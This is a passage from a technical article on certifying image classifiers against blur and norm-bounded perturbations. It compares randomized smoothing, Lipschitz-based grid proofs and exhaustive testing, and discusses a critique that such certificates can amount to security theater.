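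*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level σ depend on the image. One vote picks σ and another picks the class, and the certificate extends to the smaller of their two certified radii. The radius for the class vote is not enough on its own, because an attacker might move the image to where the classifier uses a different σ. On CIFAR-10, the method certifies 45.27% of the images at radius 0.5 and 6.65% at radius 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.25 certifies 57.02% at radius 0.5 but none from radius 1.0 upwards. The improvements of 15% to 20% in the paper's abstract are relative to an earlier method that also adapts σ.

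In the table of current results, the ℓ∞ figures are for the student networks of Melis and colleagues, and the ℓ2 figures are for the fixed noise levels that Sun and colleagues used as a baseline. The last column gives the 3×3 box blur that each ball contains on an edge image the same size as the dataset's images. The edge images are in colour except for MNIST.

| Dataset | Ball | Correct without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Blur covered |
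|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | z up to 0.30 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | z up to 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | z up to 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | z up to 0.09 |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | z up to 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 86.61% | 57.02% | z up to 0.11 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | z up to 0.04 |
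| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% | z up to 0.08 |

Higher results exist for two of the CIFAR-10 figures. At ε = 2/255, one network in the 2026 contest does about a percentage point better. At ε = 8/255, an older network called SortNet reaches 40.39% with an unusual design that limits how fast its outputs can change.

MNIST is the exception in the last column because a network certified at ε = 0.3 is also certified against a good deal of blur, even on thin strokes. A white line one pixel wide loses 2/3 of its brightness under 3×3 box blur, so the ball contains the blurred image up to z = 0.45. For photographs, norm-ball certificates cover so little blur that a separate filter certificate is necessary.

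### Attackers and cameras

A norm ball describes an attacker who can edit the image file and wants the changes to go unnoticed. Such an attacker can push every pixel in the direction that most harms the network's prediction, which sensor noise almost never does. Suppose a score adds or subtracts each of 3,072 pixel values, and each value receives independent uniform noise between −ε and ε. The most harmful pattern shifts the score by 3,072ε, while the standard deviation of the shift is only 32ε, so the worst case is 96 standard deviations from the average.

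Blur differs from norm-bounded perturbations because its worst case can occur without an attacker. If a network fails on a nine-pixel smear with a strength between 0.6 and 0.7, a shaking camera may eventually produce a similar image. A proof over the whole range of strengths therefore reflects ordinary use reasonably well, provided the kernel resembles the camera's real movement.

Filter certificates can also apply to deliberate attacks. Guo and colleagues built an attack out of motion blur, and a filter certificate covers an attacker who uses only filters in the certified set. Norm-bounded certificates are still more useful for a website that accepts uploaded images, while filter certificates are more useful for the maker of a sealed camera on a vehicle.

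### Dense sampling instead of proof

If the set of inputs is a line, testing a thousand points on it would find the failures for most networks and images. In the haze example from Paterson and colleagues, a regular grid with steps of 0.05 would have found the early failure that the binary search missed.

Testing a grid of filter strengths can still miss a narrow failure. Suppose the margin is 0.1 at every strength except between 0.503 and 0.509, where it falls linearly to −0.05 at 0.506 and then rises linearly back to 0.1. Three ReLUs can create this dip. Testing at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gives a margin of 0.1 at all 101 points, although the network is wrong between 0.505 and 0.507.

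Ruling this out takes a limit on how steeply the margin can change, known as a Lipschitz bound. Let the margin change by at most L per unit of strength, and let m_a and m_b be the margins at neighbouring test points a and b. For any z between them,

m(z) ≥ m_a − L(z − a) and m(z) ≥ m_b − L(b − z)

The average of the two right-hand sides doesn't depend on z, and m(z) is at least as large as this average:

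m(z) ≥ (m_a + m_b − L(b − a)) / 2

The grid is therefore a proof if m_a + m_b exceeds L(b − a) for every pair of neighbours. In the example with the dip, L is 50 and the step is 0.01, so the two margins would have to add up to more than 0.5. They add up to 0.2, so the test correctly gives no proof.

A small L is hard to find. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid value, but it is often very large for a deep network. Some designs keep L small. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine slope-limited convolutions with random components so that L is at most 2.

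For an ordinary network with this constant in ℓ2 distance, the difference between two scores changes by at most 2√2 times the distance between the images. Along the 3×3 box blur path for the grey edge image, this gives L = 2√2 · 2.67, or about 7.5. If blur strength is tested in steps of 0.01, a margin above 0.04 at every test point would prove robustness at all strengths.

Input splitting works in much the same way, but the verifier computes the possible slopes separately for each piece, so a steep stretch in one piece does not loosen the bounds on the others. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2024) applies Lipschitz optimisation to geometric changes, under which pixel values change nonlinearly.

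Norm certificates at a grid of blur strengths can also prove robustness at every strength in between. If a blurred image on the path has a certificate for a ball of radius ε, that ball covers a stretch of the path on both sides. On the edge image with 3×3 box blur and ε = 8/255, each ball covers a stretch of length 0.19, so six balls cover every strength from 0 to 1. With ℓ2 balls of radius 0.5 on the grey 32×32 version, three are enough. The proof also covers some pixel noise around every blurred image. It requires all the certificates to hold, including those for the most blurred images. If the certificates come from votes, a 0.1% chance of error for one ball becomes at most 0.3% for three.

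Some sets of filters are finite, such as the whole-number window sizes in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, so they can be checked exhaustively without a bound. For a 32×32 image, this takes 31 runs of the network.

Because saved pixel values are rounded, varying the strength of a blur produces only finitely many different files. When the blurred edge image is saved with 256 brightness levels, 3×3 box blur takes the dark column from level 0 to 85 and the bright column from 255 to 170 in step, so the whole range of strengths produces only 86 files. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, the pixels change level at different strengths. If full-strength blur changes the 3,072 values by ten levels on average, there are at most about 31,000 different files. A program can list the strengths at which some pixel changes level, test one image from each interval between them, and obtain a proof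 for every file that this blur can produce. This would probably take less time than Venus needed per proof on ResNet18, and it would account for rounding, which the usual certificate leaves out.

For a single filter on small images, the objection is largely right, and exhaustive testing deserves more use than it gets. But it becomes impractical as variables are added. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Free-entry blur between 0° and 45° with weights that sum to 1 needs ten variables. If the set also includes pixel noise, only a verifier or a vote over random copies might give a guarantee.

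### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate concerns the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. A classifier that labels every image "stop sign" has a perfect certificate for each one. An image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate for the wrong class.

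This criticism applies fully to filter certificates that a system computes while in use. If blur has already caused a network to misclassify a sign, a certificate for the blurred photograph may only prove that further blur would not change the wrong answer. This problem does not arise on a labelled test set, because certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that academic papers use labelled test sets, but they object that deployed systems don't have labels to check against.

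They also warn that attackers can exploit certificates. A certified radius shows where no counterexample exists, so an attacker can skip that region and search elsewhere. This matters little for accidental blur, such as that from a shaking hand, but it would matter if someone chose the blur deliberately.

Another criticism is that attackers can use changes outside the certified set. Cullen and colleagues mention rotations and shifts, which ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls are unlikely to cover, and calculate how much protection remains when an attacker uses a different norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Filter certificates partly answer this criticism by covering realistic changes that norm balls miss, but each one covers a narrower set. A buyer who reads "certified against motion blur" might reasonably expect protection at every angle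 and length, when the proof covers only one angle and one kernel.

Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little to most users. A radius of 2 might contain many other normal images or none. Filter certificates are easier to interpret, since a user can see what "horizontal blur of nine pixels, up to 60% strength" looks like. Cullen and colleagues also want realistic tests and fair comparisons of computing requirements, and they point out that the verification contest leaves out randomised smoothing. Research on blur also lacks a direct comparison. The experiments with voting classifiers and those with verifiers used different networks and filters, so they don't show which approach gives more protection for the same computing time.

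Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about everything outside the certified set. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives a fuller defence of norm-bounded certificates. It treats resistance to small pixel changes as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and argues that proofs end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. It also suggests that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not fundamentally conflict. The 20-point accuracy gap between teacher and student on CIFAR-10 shows that the conflict is still large in practice, at least at ε = 8/255.

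The defence is convincing for the exact set covered by the proof, but so is the criticism of how people might describe that set. Most of the disagreement about blur would go away if every certificate specified the kernel, the range of strengths, how borders and rounding are treated, and whether the original image was sharp and its label known.
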